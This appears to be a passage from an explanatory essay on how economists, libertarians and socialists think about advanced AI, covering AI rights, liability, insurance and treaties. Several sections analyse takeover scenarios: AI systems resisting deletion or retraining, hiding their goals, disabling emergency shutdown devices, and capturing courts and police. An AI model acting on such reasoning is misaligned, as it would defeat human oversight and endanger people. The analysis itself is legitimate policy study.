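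As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson would want them to be as capable as possible and to obey the law, since that makes them good trading partners. Once they far surpass people, choosing what kind of robots to want becomes more like choosing a country to retire in. People will have few skills to offer, so they will mainly need the robots to respect their property. He expects even a modest "retirement income" to buy a comfortable life in such a rich world. But he adds the condition that robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves, which would give them a selfish reason to maintain the law that protects people.

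The comparison with retirement has a weakness, since young workers expect to retire one day but no AI system expects to become human.

### A game without rights

Today's law treats AI systems purely as property. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this could lead to catastrophic conflict once AI systems can plan for themselves and have some goals that people don't share.

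A company can delete or retrain an AI system it owns. It will want to do so if the system spends computing power on its own goals, because a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. The system can't achieve its goals if it is deleted, so it has a reason to resist. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will side with the company, so the system has a reason to disable them as well. Neither side wants to make a limited attack, since the other could recover and retaliate.

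Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between people and AI systems. For people, "attacking" means deleting, retraining or completely controlling the AI, while for the AI it means permanently stopping people from pursuing their own goals.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | Both get 1,000 | People get 5,000, AI gets 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People get 0, AI gets 5,000 | Both get 3,000 |

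This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between two developers. Each side gets more by attacking, whether the other attacks (1,000 instead of nothing) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000), so both attack and get 1,000 each.

The threat of punishment wouldn't deter the AI from fighting, because it already expects to be deleted. A right not to be deleted might help. If people then exploited the AI instead of destroying it, and it got 1,500 while they got 3,500, both sides would prefer this to their alternatives. The AI would get 1,000 by fighting, and people would get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone.

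But this peace is fragile. People have to give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 themselves, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since everything the AI gains from it comes out of their share.

### A game with contracts

People and AI systems could sign a contract not to attack each other, but no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts instead. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use for any purpose.

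An AI system would need three rights to be paid for its work and keep the money. It would need to be able to enforce contracts, or customers could refuse to pay. It would need to be able to own property, or its developer could confiscate the payment. And it would need to be able to sue for damage, or a customer could threaten to destroy it unless it worked for free.

Suppose an AI sells a customer a vaccine, and each side gains 3 from an honest trade. Without courts, a customer who takes the vaccine and doesn't pay gets 5, and the AI gets nothing. With courts, that customer has to pay in the end and both sides bear legal costs. Each then gets 2, so the customer does better by trading honestly.

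In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, the host, Filan, asked whether reputation could do the same job as legal rights. Somebody had stolen his phone in Britain, and going to court there would have cost more than the phone. Salib agreed that everyday trade relies heavily on reputation. But he thinks reputation works best in small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and it can't stop an owner from legally emptying an AI system's account.

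An attack is still worth 5,000, while a single trade is worth 3. But an attack can happen only once, and trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than an attack is worth.

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | Both get 1,000 | People get 5,000, AI gets 0 |
| **People trade** | People get 0, AI gets 5,000 | Both get more than 5,000 |

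Each side now does best by trading if the other trades, but still does best by attacking if the other attacks. This is a stag hunt, so peace depends on each side trusting the other to trade. Let *V* be the total value of trade to each side and *p* the probability that the other side will trade. Trading is worth *pV*, and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), so trading is better if *p* is above 1,000/(*V* − 4,000). Each side has to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the other will trade if *V* is 5,001, but only more than 10 per cent sure if *V* is 14,000.

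Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be enormous, which would make peace fairly easy to reach. They recommend granting the rights early, before AI systems are strong enough to attack. People would give up some profit by doing this, so it would be a believable sign that they intended to trade.

Their model does not allow for later gains being worth less than earlier ones. They say that allowing for this would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but sometimes no number would be enough. If each trade is worth a fraction *δ* of the one before, an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, attacking would be worth more than trading to anyone who discounted the future by more than about 20 per cent a year. An AI system that expected its developer to replace it within months might well discount the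 future that steeply.

The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 no matter how much it has already earned. A real AI system might trade for ten years, keep its earnings and then attack. People are therefore safe only while the AI expects to gain enough from future trade, however much it has traded with them in the past.

### How long will people have something to sell?

Trade seems to discourage violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases both sides had something the other wanted, and neither could replace the other with a machine. Even then, trade doesn't guarantee peace, since the European powers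 were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

People could sell land and other resources to AI systems, but once they had sold everything, they would have to sell their labour. A clerk's comparative advantage in writing letters doesn't guarantee a living wage, as the earlier example showed. Salib and Goldstein add that whether an AI system gains by hiring people depends on what the system is short of.

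Suppose a technician who maintains computers needs 50 kilowatt-hours of energy a day for food, heating and transport. A robot could do the same work with 10 kilowatt-hours and an hour's use of an advanced chip. An AI system that is short of chips gains by hiring the technician. If it is short of energy, it saves 40 kilowatt-hours a day by using the robot, and it would also benefit from having the technician's 50.

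Salib and Goldstein think that more capable AI might solve this problem itself. It could invent fusion reactors, for instance, and then chips would be scarce instead of energy. But AI systems might also run short of land or metal, which people need too. The argument gives people reason to hope they will remain useful, but they can't count on it.

### Many guards against one thief

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett makes a related case for giving AI agents economic freedom. He expects the first agents with goals of their own to be too weak to take over the world. He argues that such agents have good reason to hide their goals or escape if people can delete them at any moment, but that many could pursue their goals openly if they could own property and trade.

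An AI agent of roughly human ability that wanted as many paper clips as possible could steal them, but then the authorities might shut it down and it would make no more. It would probably do better by getting a job and buying wire to make them. If an agent turned out to want what people want, people would lose little by giving it freedom, because it could give them its earnings. Barnett doesn't propose to abandon technical controls on AI, and he wouldn't grant agents every right they ask for.

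Critics object that AI agents will look for ways around the law whatever it allows. An AI that makes paper clips and can own a factory may still want its neighbour's factory, and may find a way to take it without anyone noticing. Barnett answers that crime usually fails because institutions punish it. This is convincing only if the police can catch an agent that is good at hiding what it does.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why AI systems might help enforce the law even if they cared nothing for people. Members of a large group can agree to side with anyone who is attacked. A rogue system that robbed people would then face all the other systems that wanted to keep their own property safe. To succeed, it would have to recruit a majority in secret, and any system it approached could report it.

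The other systems might also hold back because seizing people's property would set a precedent. Suppose people own 5 per cent of all wealth, and the AI systems seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each becomes about 5.3 per cent richer. But a majority that has robbed one minority may go on to rob another. If taking part gives a system more than a 5 per cent chance of later losing everything, it loses on average.

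This protection fails if one system is stronger than all the others combined, and it weakens if there is an obvious line between victims and robbers. AI systems might see robbing humans as a special case that endangers none of them, and each would then expect the others to join in. The essay therefore favors a wide range of robots and mixtures of robot and human, which would blur the line, and strongly warns against separate laws for people and machines.

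### Rights that the strong ignored

The history of colonisation suggests that legal rights may do little to protect people who can't enforce them. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States that recognised their land. They farmed, traded with their neighbours and adopted a written constitution. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Six years later, American troops drove most of them west anyway, and thousands died.

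The Cherokee had goods to sell and a court judgment in their favour. But the settlers wanted the land more than they wanted to trade, and the settlers' government commanded the army. The courts did eventually help the Sioux. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million for the Black Hills, which the United States had taken in 1877. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land back.

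Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portugal, where the Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent to seize their wealth. Foreign merchants became reluctant to lend to Portuguese ones, and the country's trade suffered. Salib and Goldstein use this to show that contracts are worth little without protection from violence. The example also shows that the powerful sometimes destroy profitable trade even though their own country loses by it.

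People would have an advantage that colonised peoples lacked, because AI systems would begin within a legal order that people had already built, while colonists arrived with their own laws and governments. But AI systems with enough influence could rewrite the law without openly breaking it, for example by taxing human property heavily or giving themselves the right to buy it at a low price.

Salib and Goldstein's calculation about war suggests how much people could keep. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each would expect to get 40 per cent from fighting. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gave them more.

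Now suppose AI systems have a 95 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 2 per cent of everything. They would expect to get 93.1 per cent by fighting, so they would accept peace only if people kept no more than 6.9 per cent. If the law gave people half of everything, the AI systems would expect to gain by overthrowing it.

Salib and Goldstein respond by proposing to make war more destructive. If a war would destroy 20 per cent instead of 2, the AI systems would expect to get 76 per cent by fighting, and people could keep up to 24 per cent. They suggest a system that might shut down AI, or one that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Losing chip production would hurt AI systems much more than people. But the AI systems would have good reason to disable such a device before they attacked, and people would have to make sure that nobody set it off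 by accident or used it for blackmail.

### Could property make AI systems too powerful?

An AI system with property rights can keep what it earns and invest it. Suppose such systems own 1 per cent of all wealth, earn 10 per cent a year on it and reinvest everything, while everyone else's wealth grows by 3 per cent a year. The AI systems would own half of all wealth in about 70 years. Without property rights, their earnings would have gone to the systems' owners. The rights could therefore speed up gradual disempowerment even if every AI system obeyed the law.

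Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with violent conflict between AI systems and people. They argue that giving AI systems rights makes little difference if people can easily control the systems, or if the systems could destroy people with almost no loss to themselves. In the second case, they write, "We are dead either way." They think rights matter for systems between these extremes, and that at worst rights would delay a conflict that would otherwise happen immediately.

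Salib and Goldstein admit that postponing a conflict between people and AI systems could make it worse. An AI system might use its earnings to become so strong that people could no longer win. So they would attach duties to the rights. For example, the law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence. The systems would have to report how they used their computing power. Fines would reflect how far an offence helped a system escape control, even if the offence had done no harm yet. Salib and Goldstein also advise against giving AI systems rights to privacy or to make unlimited copies of themselves.

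Such rules would slow the growth of AI power, but would also draw the line between people and machines that *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns about. AI systems under stricter laws than people would share a grievance and have an obvious group to join. If they lived under the same laws as people, they could copy themselves without limit and outnumber people within days. Hanson's idea of one law for everybody is therefore hard to combine with Salib and Goldstein's safeguards.

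The case for rights also depends on what would happen without them. In Salib and Goldstein's game, both sides attack if the AI has no rights, so almost anything would be an improvement. They acknowledge that the game could instead be chicken or a stag hunt from the start. If people could keep AI systems under control long enough to solve the alignment problem, rights would give those systems more power for little benefit. In an earlier draft, Salib and Goldstein say the best solution is to delay powerful AI agents until they are reliably safe, but they doubt that governments would enforce a delay effectively worldwide.

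### What the protection requires

Property rights and contracts would protect people only if AI systems couldn't take over the courts and police. If AI kept the land register, drafted judges' rulings and flew police drones, it could rob people without changing any laws, by altering the register and ignoring their complaints. Paper copies of the register and human officers would help only if the officers could still overrule the AI. Several AI systems from different developers could check one another, but that wouldn't work if they all gained from the same theft.

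People would also need enough property to live on, since a law against theft doesn't help someone who owns nothing. But the more people owned, the more AI systems could gain by seizing it. In the earlier example, AI systems could increase their wealth by 5.3 per cent by seizing a human share of 5 per cent. If people owned half of everything, AI systems could double their wealth. The form of the property may matter as much as the amount. If people and AI systems held shares in the same companies through the same register, AI systems might avoid cancelling the human shares because doing so could make their own less secure.

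Finally, no AI system or alliance should be stronger than all the others. A commenter on Hanson's essay similarly argued that good laws must include effective ways to prevent the centralisation of power. Having many AI systems isn't enough, because a million copies of one model might have the same goals and act together. Salib and Goldstein's game treats all AI systems as a single player partly for this reason. If that is realistic, there will be no other AI systems to take people's side, and people's safety will depend entirely on what they can still sell or destroy.

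## What do libertarians and classical liberals conclude?

Many libertarians oppose any limit on AI developers. Others argue from the same principles that developers have no right to continue, because they are risking the lives of people who never agreed to the risk. Both groups think it is wrong to start using force against a peaceful person. They disagree about whether a government does this when it stops a company from training a model, or whether the company does it by training a model that might kill everybody.

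### The cost of waiting

The best-known case for open competition is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI. He argues that everything good depends on economic growth, that only technology can sustain growth forever because population and natural resources have limits, and that free markets are the best way to develop technology. Over fifty years, an economy grows to 4.4 times its size at 3 per cent a year and 2.7 times at 2 per cent, so a rule that cut annual growth from 3 to 2 per cent would leave people's grandchildren almost 40 per cent poorer.

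Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value they create. By that figure, a slowdown would cost the public 49 times as much as it cost the companies. But the estimate covers only the benefits of past inventions. If a developer also bears only a tiny share of the harm from a disaster, the same reasoning suggests that companies will build too little harmless AI and too much dangerous AI.

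Andreessen's harshest claim is that slowing AI down causes deaths, and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths. That is 0.075 per cent of the world's 8 billion people, so a delay that reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points would still save lives on average. Andreessen therefore has to assume that the risk is tiny or that waiting doesn't reduce it. He argues for neither in the manifesto, which lists "existential risk" among the names of a campaign to demoralise society.

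The word "murder" also fits badly with libertarian principles, which usually distinguish harming people from failing to help them. A scientist who retires early doesn't murder the people the research might have saved. Andreessen could reply that a government ban is different because it forcibly stops people who want to help. But police who stop a drunk ambulance driver don't murder the patient, so whether a ban amounts to murder depends on whether the developer was endangering anyone.

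Andreessen also thinks comparative advantage guarantees high employment no matter how good technology becomes, but a job that pays the letter writer's $2 a day would not help a worker much.

### Growth for its own sake

*Effective accelerationists*, or e/acc, want to speed up technology as a matter of principle. A founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starts from physics, claiming that the universe favours matter that captures more energy and uses it to copy itself. It also claims that capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to whoever uses them best. It argues that regulators can't match this because they see only part of the system and rely on crude models of it, and because one corrupt official at the top can harm every level below.

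The text also appeals to the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that, roughly, a population adapts faster the more its members differ in fitness. Suppose half of an economy consists of firms growing at 2 per cent a year and the other half of firms growing at 6 per cent. The average growth rate starts at 4 per cent and rises by about 0.04 percentage points after a year, because the faster firms have become a larger part of the economy. If the rates are 0 and 8 per cent, it rises by about 0.15 points. Doubling the difference between firms makes the average rise about four times as fast, so a regulator who makes all firms work the same way gives up a good deal of improvement.

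Market experimentation works only if one failure doesn't bring down the other experiments. When a bad restaurant closes, the others remain open and can learn from its mistakes. But if one experiment can end all the others, trying a greater variety of them raises the chance of disaster.

Fitness in Fisher's theorem also means only the ability to multiply, and machines that make nothing but machines would be very good at that. The e/acc text accepts this more readily than most people would, since it declares no particular allegiance to biological life. One reader compared its appeal to the "will of the universe" to a doctor who won't treat a cancer patient because her body would make good nutrients for younger organisms. Andreessen, who lists two of the movement's leading figures among his "patron saints", insists that technology and markets together work for people. The models of selection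 raise the question of whether they will continue to do so.

### Millions of users or one agency

The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* makes a more conventional case. Responding to reports that President Trump planned to replace state AI laws with a single federal standard, it argues that Congress should instead stop the states from restricting AI without giving federal agencies new powers.

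The argument applies Hayek's view that knowledge is scattered among many people. Millions of users notice when an AI product misleads or offends them, and the company has to fix the product or lose customers. If a teenager becomes obsessed with an AI companion, for example, public outcry forces the company to respond. A regulatory agency would know much less and react more slowly. People also blame officials when something goes wrong but seldom for being too careful, because nobody sees the medicine that a rule delayed or the company that never started.

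The article adds the historian Robert Higgs's idea of *regime uncertainty*. Higgs argued that private investment stayed low in the late 1930s because businesses no longer trusted the government to keep the rules stable. This is a good argument against a stream of new regulations, but a single clear rule that everyone expected to last could reduce the uncertainty.

All of this assumes that AI's errors "become visible instantly" and that companies can correct them afterwards. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that insults people, less reasonable for an agent that misleads customers about defects they can't detect, and false for an error that kills everyone. OpenAI stopped and corrected course after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but it could do so because the attack was limited and somebody noticed.

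Although The Daily Economy opposes regulation, it accepts that governments may regulate AI used as a weapon. It praises them for regulating nuclear weapons successfully but complains that they stifled nuclear power. Much of the dispute is over whether advanced AI is more like nuclear weapons or nuclear power.

### Why regulators may serve the companies

Fortune (2023) describes *regulatory capture* as wealthy companies designing rules that only they can meet. In the classic 1971 version of the theory, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain their own regulation and shape it for their benefit.

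Suppose a licensing rule protects five AI companies from new competitors and raises prices by $5 a year for each of 100 million customers. The companies gain $100 million each, so each would willingly spend $10 million on lobbying, but no customer would give up an afternoon to save $5. Voters also have little reason to study AI policy, because anyone who spends a week on it gives up that week and will almost certainly not change the result. Politicians therefore hear mostly from the companies.

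In an essay for his firm, a16z, Andreessen applies the theory of the Baptists and the bootleggers to people who warn about AI. He adds that the bootleggers win, because the law that the sincere reformers get passed gives a cartel to the cynics, who understand how it will work in practice.

The theory predicts too few safety rules as well as too many rules that protect companies from competition. Suppose a safety rule would cost the same five companies $100 million each and make each of 100 million people safer by an amount they value at $10. The rule's benefit of $1 billion is twice its cost, but the companies will fight it and hardly anybody will campaign for it. Investors can be bootleggers too. a16z later complained that the funders of safety groups often gain from holding back competitors, but a16z invests in AI start-ups and so gains from lighter rules.

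Regulatory capture is therefore a reason to choose rules carefully. Licences that officials can refuse are easily used to keep out new companies. Requiring companies to pay for the harm they cause is harder to abuse, and many libertarians prefer this remedy.

### A state that can stop anything

Some libertarians would distrust even a regulator that no company had captured. To stop dangerous AI, a government would need to know who owns advanced chips and what they use them for, and be able to shut the chips down. It could use the same powers against a newspaper or an opposition party.

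The powers needed to enforce a ban might also have to grow. If costs keep falling at the rate Epoch AI estimated, matching a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in eight years. A government that began by monitoring a few companies would end up monitoring anyone who could spend that much. A ban would probably slow the fall in costs, since fewer people would be looking for better methods, but the government might have to restrict what researchers publish to keep it slow.

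The premise is that governments rarely give up powers they acquire in an emergency. Higgs argued in a 1987 book that the American government grew in each major crisis of the twentieth century and never shrank all the way back. In 1943, for instance, Congress made employers withhold income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and employers still do this. But governments have given up other wartime powers, such as rationing.

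### A price for risking everyone's life

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed "apocalypse insurance" in 2023. He starts from the libertarian adage that your right to swing your fist ends where my nose begins. If a factory covers the neighbourhood in lead dust, most libertarians would make the owner pay for the damage, even if they don't approve of regulation in general, because the owner is harming people who never agreed to it.

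Making owners pay for damage after it happens works only if they can afford it. A company worth $100 billion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay at most 1 per cent of it, so it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $100 billion or $10 trillion. Insurance can close part of this gap. If each of a hundred people has a 1 per cent chance of causing damage worth ten times what they own, they can expect one accident among them, and they can cover it if each pays in a tenth of their wealth.

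Hanson proposes a similar approach in *Foom Liability*. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden, explosive increase in an AI's abilities.) He would hold developers liable for certain kinds of AI damage however careful they had been, as the law already does for people who use dynamite or keep tigers. He would add punitive damages for harms likely to go unpunished. If courts penalized only one case in four, they would have to charge four times the damage. Developers would also need insurance if they might cause more harm than they could pay for.

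The insurer would then have its own reasons to make AI safer. LawAI, a legal research organisation, describes how car insurers act as private regulators by offering safety training and installing devices that monitor driving, because fewer crashes mean fewer claims. Similarly, an insurer could offer lower premiums to an AI company that tests its agents before giving them access to a hospital's computers.

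None of this works for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, and an insurer that would never have to pay could charge almost nothing. Soares concludes that the developer must pay everybody in advance to be allowed to put them at risk.

To work out that price, economists look at how much money people accept for taking small risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to do a job with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing them, then 10,000 such workers together receive $10 million for one expected death. At that rate, a 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people costs 0.01 × 8 billion × $10 million, or $800 trillion, which is about seven times what the world produces in a year.

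| Chance that AI kills everyone | Payment to each person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $1 million | $8,000 trillion |
| 1 per cent | $100,000 | $800 trillion |
| 0.1 per cent | $10,000 | $80 trillion |
| One in a million | $10 | $80 billion |
| One in a billion | 1 cent | $80 million |

The figure of $10 million per life comes from rich countries, and people in poorer countries accept less. Even at $1 million per life, a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone would cost $80 trillion. That estimate may be too low, because it leaves out everyone who would never be born and people want more than proportional compensation for large risks. Soares would include the value of the whole future and let developers borrow against their expected success.

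Such a price would give developers an enormous incentive to be careful. At the original rate, lowering the risk from 1 to 0.5 per cent would save $400 trillion, far more than anyone has ever spent on safety research.

### Doesn't everything carry some risk?

Critics object that every activity puts strangers at some risk. Planes occasionally crash into houses, so if any risk violated people's rights, nobody could fly. Soares accepts the comparison and would in principle charge for that risk too. If planes have a one-in-100-million chance of killing you at home this year, airlines owe you 10 cents, but collecting it would cost more than that. Libertarians can therefore ignore tiny risks and still object to one that would call for $100,000 in compensation per person. Drivers have a further excuse, since they each impose about as much risk as they accept from others, and they all get to drive.

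Some libertarians set a stricter test for using force. Murray Rothbard, one of the most uncompromising, held that a threat has to be palpable, immediate and direct, and show itself in an overt act. Training a model that might turn out to be dangerous probably doesn't meet this standard. Rothbard's test stops people from using force against others just because they fear them, but it assumes that the victim can still act once the threat is obvious. If an AI hid its intentions until it was strong enough to win, it might be too late to stop it by the time the threat was obvious.

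Consent is a harder problem for Soares. Some people would turn down $100,000 for a 1 per cent risk of death, while a dying patient who hoped that AI would find a cure might pay to have it sooner. If everyone can refuse, one person can stop the whole project, which a strict libertarian should dislike. They should also dislike a court setting a standard price, because those who refuse have to sell anyway, like a homeowner whose house stands in the way of a new road.

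Someone also has to estimate the risk. Soares suggests prediction markets, where people bet money on what will happen, but nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end. A pessimist can instead take the money now and repay more if the world survives, though few people will lend on those terms for decades.

Apocalypse insurance also covers only death and similar harms, not gradual disempowerment, in which each step could be a voluntary sale. Libertarians normally think the winner of fair competition owes the loser nothing. One suggestion is to give every living person a share of resources that nobody owns yet, such as other stars, before AI systems claim them. Even then, a persuasive AI might talk people into selling their shares for too little.

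Soares doubts that the world could run his scheme. He would prefer people to enforce it by refusing to trade with developers who don't pay, but since no such arrangement exists, he supports having states enforce a worldwide shutdown of AI development. He regards this as a last resort and doesn't expect it to work well.

### Force that people can avoid

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades and wrote a book on it with Soares, defends such a shutdown in more detail in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He accepts the libertarian point that all law ultimately rests on violence, but thinks it matters whether people can predict and avoid that violence. Taxpayers know that nobody will shoot them if they pay, while a bandit's victims have no such assurance.

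Yudkowsky then asks whom a product endangers. If it endangers only customers who know the risk, he leaves the decision to them and the company. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities or countries can try different laws and people can choose where to live. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, governments have to regulate it by treaty. This approach leaves most products alone, and Yudkowsky and The Daily Economy might well agree about an ordinary coding assistant. But he puts superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in the group that requires a treaty.

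He thinks a partial ban would achieve little. If one country closed its data centres, companies would build them elsewhere, and if a chief executive resigned, someone else would take over. He condemns attacks on AI companies, such as the firebombing of Sam Altman's house, because he thinks they are wrong and, for the same reason, useless. His organisation has drafted a treaty that would gather the most advanced AI chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the others would destroy it with conventional weapons.

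Yudkowsky responds to the fear that this would require a worldwide tyranny by saying that people once predicted the same about nuclear weapons. Governments greatly slowed the spread of the bomb without a world dictator. The precedent supports him on tyranny but is less encouraging about whether a treaty would work. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI treaty with nine exceptions would have failed. It might still delay superintelligence, and large data centres are hard to hide.

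One reader objected that states aren't always predictable. Prosecutors choose whom to charge, and governments make exceptions for themselves. When Parliament fought Charles I, it was the king who had broken the rules. Predictability also doesn't make a law just, as Yudkowsky admits, since a peasant may know exactly how much of the harvest the lord will take. Yudkowsky's argument limits the state according to who is in danger, and governments could exaggerate the danger to get more power.

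### The state as a tragic necessity

Some classical liberals fall between these positions, wanting a small state but expecting it to deal with catastrophes. One of the most influential is Dean Ball, who according to Persuasion was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In *Welcome to Hyperdimensional*, the introduction to his newsletter, he says government's main tasks are keeping citizens secure, upholding the rule of law and protecting property. He doubts that government can ensure AI's spread through society is wholly beneficial.

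Ball says he opposes almost all AI regulation, but after leaving the administration he wrote an article with a former Biden adviser in favour of guardrails against catastrophic risk. He had also told Lawfare, a legal affairs website, that it was a good idea for developers to publish their safety plans. One reason is that American courts generally ask whether a company took reasonable care, and published plans help to show what counts as reasonable care. If four developers test whether their agents can escape and the fifth doesn't, someone harmed by the fifth has a much stronger case. The state then doesn't have to decide in advance which tests are best, though this works only for harms that leave victims.

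Accelerationists who had been Ball's allies called him a turncoat for the article. He replied that he sees the state as "a kind of tragic necessity", which people tolerate because they can't imagine a civilisation working without it. AI might one day do enough of the state's work to make a civilisation without a state possible. The idea intrigues Ball as a classical liberal, but he fears it as a conservative because he distrusts plans to remake the world from above, including libertarian ones.

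Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* quotes this passage as evidence that classical liberalism is in trouble. Classical liberals oppose state interference because they think markets make everyone richer and fear that intervention leads to tyranny. But AI industry leaders warn of a permanent underclass, and many of them, influenced by Bostrom, believe they are building something that could rule the world. If they are right, leaving them alone would also allow the world to be remade from above.

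Ball answered that he doesn't expect a singleton, and compared AI with the industrial revolution, which also changed the world in ways nobody could have predicted, often without people choosing it. It turned out well, though he thinks a reasonable person at the time could have opposed it. The evidence that rival developers quickly catch up with the leader supports Ball on the singleton. The comparison with the industrial revolution helps him less on the underclass, because factories needed workers, who could strike and eventually vote. Chronicles' *Trump, Anthropic, and What We Should Fear from AI*, a criticism from the right, goes further, arguing that the choice between state and market becomes irrelevant once a superintelligence exists.

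### How much danger, and how much trust?

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was above 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In a forecasting tournament whose results were published in 2023, the typical estimate among forecasters with the best records was 0.38 per cent by 2100. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Neil Chilson (2026) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares make an extraordinary claim and support it with a string of thought experiments. A review on Lawfare also calls their thesis unproven.

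Developers could owe compensation even for an unproven danger. Suppose you think there is a 1 per cent chance that Hubinger is right about a 10 per cent risk, and otherwise there is no risk. The overall risk is then 0.1 per cent, and the developers owe you $10,000. But multiplying a small chance by a huge loss can justify stopping almost anything, so anyone who proposes such numbers needs some evidence for them. Libertarians disagree about who has to provide evidence. Those who see a ban as the first use of force want its supporters to prove the danger, while those who see the risk itself as an attack want the developers to prove safety.

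Whether the harm is reversible matters as much as how likely it is. If people can recover from AI's mistakes, it makes sense to let companies experiment and make them pay for accidents, as Hanson suggests. If they can't, waiting for evidence may take too long. A government can lift a ban that proves unnecessary, unless the ban has helped create a tyranny that nobody can remove.

Suppose a law makes extinction *x* percentage points less likely and lasting tyranny *y* points more likely, and that such tyranny would be a fraction *t* as bad as extinction. Ignoring any harm from delay, the law is worthwhile if *x* is greater than *ty*. If *t* is a quarter and the law cuts extinction risk by 2 points, it is worthwhile as long as it raises the risk of tyranny by less than 8 points. Andreessen would put *x* close to zero, and Yudkowsky would put it very high.

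Libertarians usually assume that *y* is positive, because the law gives the state more power. That is less obvious if companies are building AI that could replace soldiers and officials. Without a law, a government could buy those systems and no longer need its citizens' cooperation, or a company could use them to rule in the government's place. A treaty that kept such systems from existing might then make tyranny less likely, provided that the inspectors didn't keep any themselves.

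## What do socialists conclude?

Socialists first ask who owns an AI developer, whereas libertarians mostly argue about when the state may stop it. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the American socialist magazine Jacobin, Garrison Lovely (2024) sums up the problem as "capitalism versus humanity". He argues that the danger comes from companies that have to maximise profit, because they keep the money if AI succeeds while everyone else shares a risk they never agreed to.

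Lovely expects market pressure to make companies hand more and more power to AI. An obedient AI that could do any job would be ideal for employers because it would never need a break. His 2026 book *Obsolete* describes the industry's goal as a machine that produces labour itself. He calls the project "an inequality engine" that turns capital into other people's unemployment.

People who prefer markets can accept part of this. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, a post on the blog grecowansley, argues that aligning AI is a special case of aligning companies with human needs. Companies pursue what customers will pay for, which only roughly matches what is good for people. Purdue Pharma, for example, played down how addictive its painkiller OxyContin was. Doctors kept prescribing it, pharmacies kept selling it, and consultants at McKinsey suggested paying distributors a rebate for every overdose.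 They all earned money from the same sales, so they didn't have to conspire. The post warns that AI could replace employees whose consciences sometimes hold a company back.

The sociologist Mark Carrigan thinks that people who fear an AI catastrophe avoid the subject of capitalism. In a blog post, he criticizes the physicist Max Tegmark for blaming the AI race on Moloch in an interview. Carrigan calls this a "folkloric notion" that takes the place of political economy, the study of how ownership and power shape markets. He has a point, because the payoff of 4 for racing alone is fixed in the game with two developers, while in reality investors and lawmakers help to set that payoff and could change it. Still, Alexander's idea of Moloch also covers arms races between governments, which a theory of capitalism alone would leave out.

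These writers combine three claims that could each be true without the others: profit causes the AI race, profit distorts what developers build, and private ownership determines who gains.

### Does profit cause the race?

Lovely's best evidence comes from companies whose founders had aims besides profit. In 2017, DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google because they worried about what it would do with their inventions. Google gave them and their staff more pay and stock, and they stayed. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google declared a "code red" and later rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, despite objections from some employees, one of whom called Bard "a pathological liar".

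OpenAI's non-profit board had a legal duty to humanity instead of investors. In November 2023 it fired Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered jobs to all OpenAI's employees, most of whom threatened to leave, and Altman returned within a week. The employees also had money at stake, since the firing had disrupted a planned sale of their shares. The episode shows how hard it is for a board to overrule the people who supply a company's money and labour. It is weaker evidence that profit took priority over safety, because later reporting found that the board had acted mainly out of distrust of Altman.

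Profit seems to better explain why AI labs find it hard to slow down than why they set out to build such powerful AI. One developer told Lovely that the leaders of these labs typically believe AI will make money unnecessary, and seek profit largely to attract funding. But the investors then press for returns.

### Does profit distort what developers build?

According to Spectre's *Toward AI Realism*, developers create large models to maximise profit. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the lawyer and programmer Butterick argues that this leads developers to favour AI that replaces workers over AI that helps them, because employers will pay more for it.

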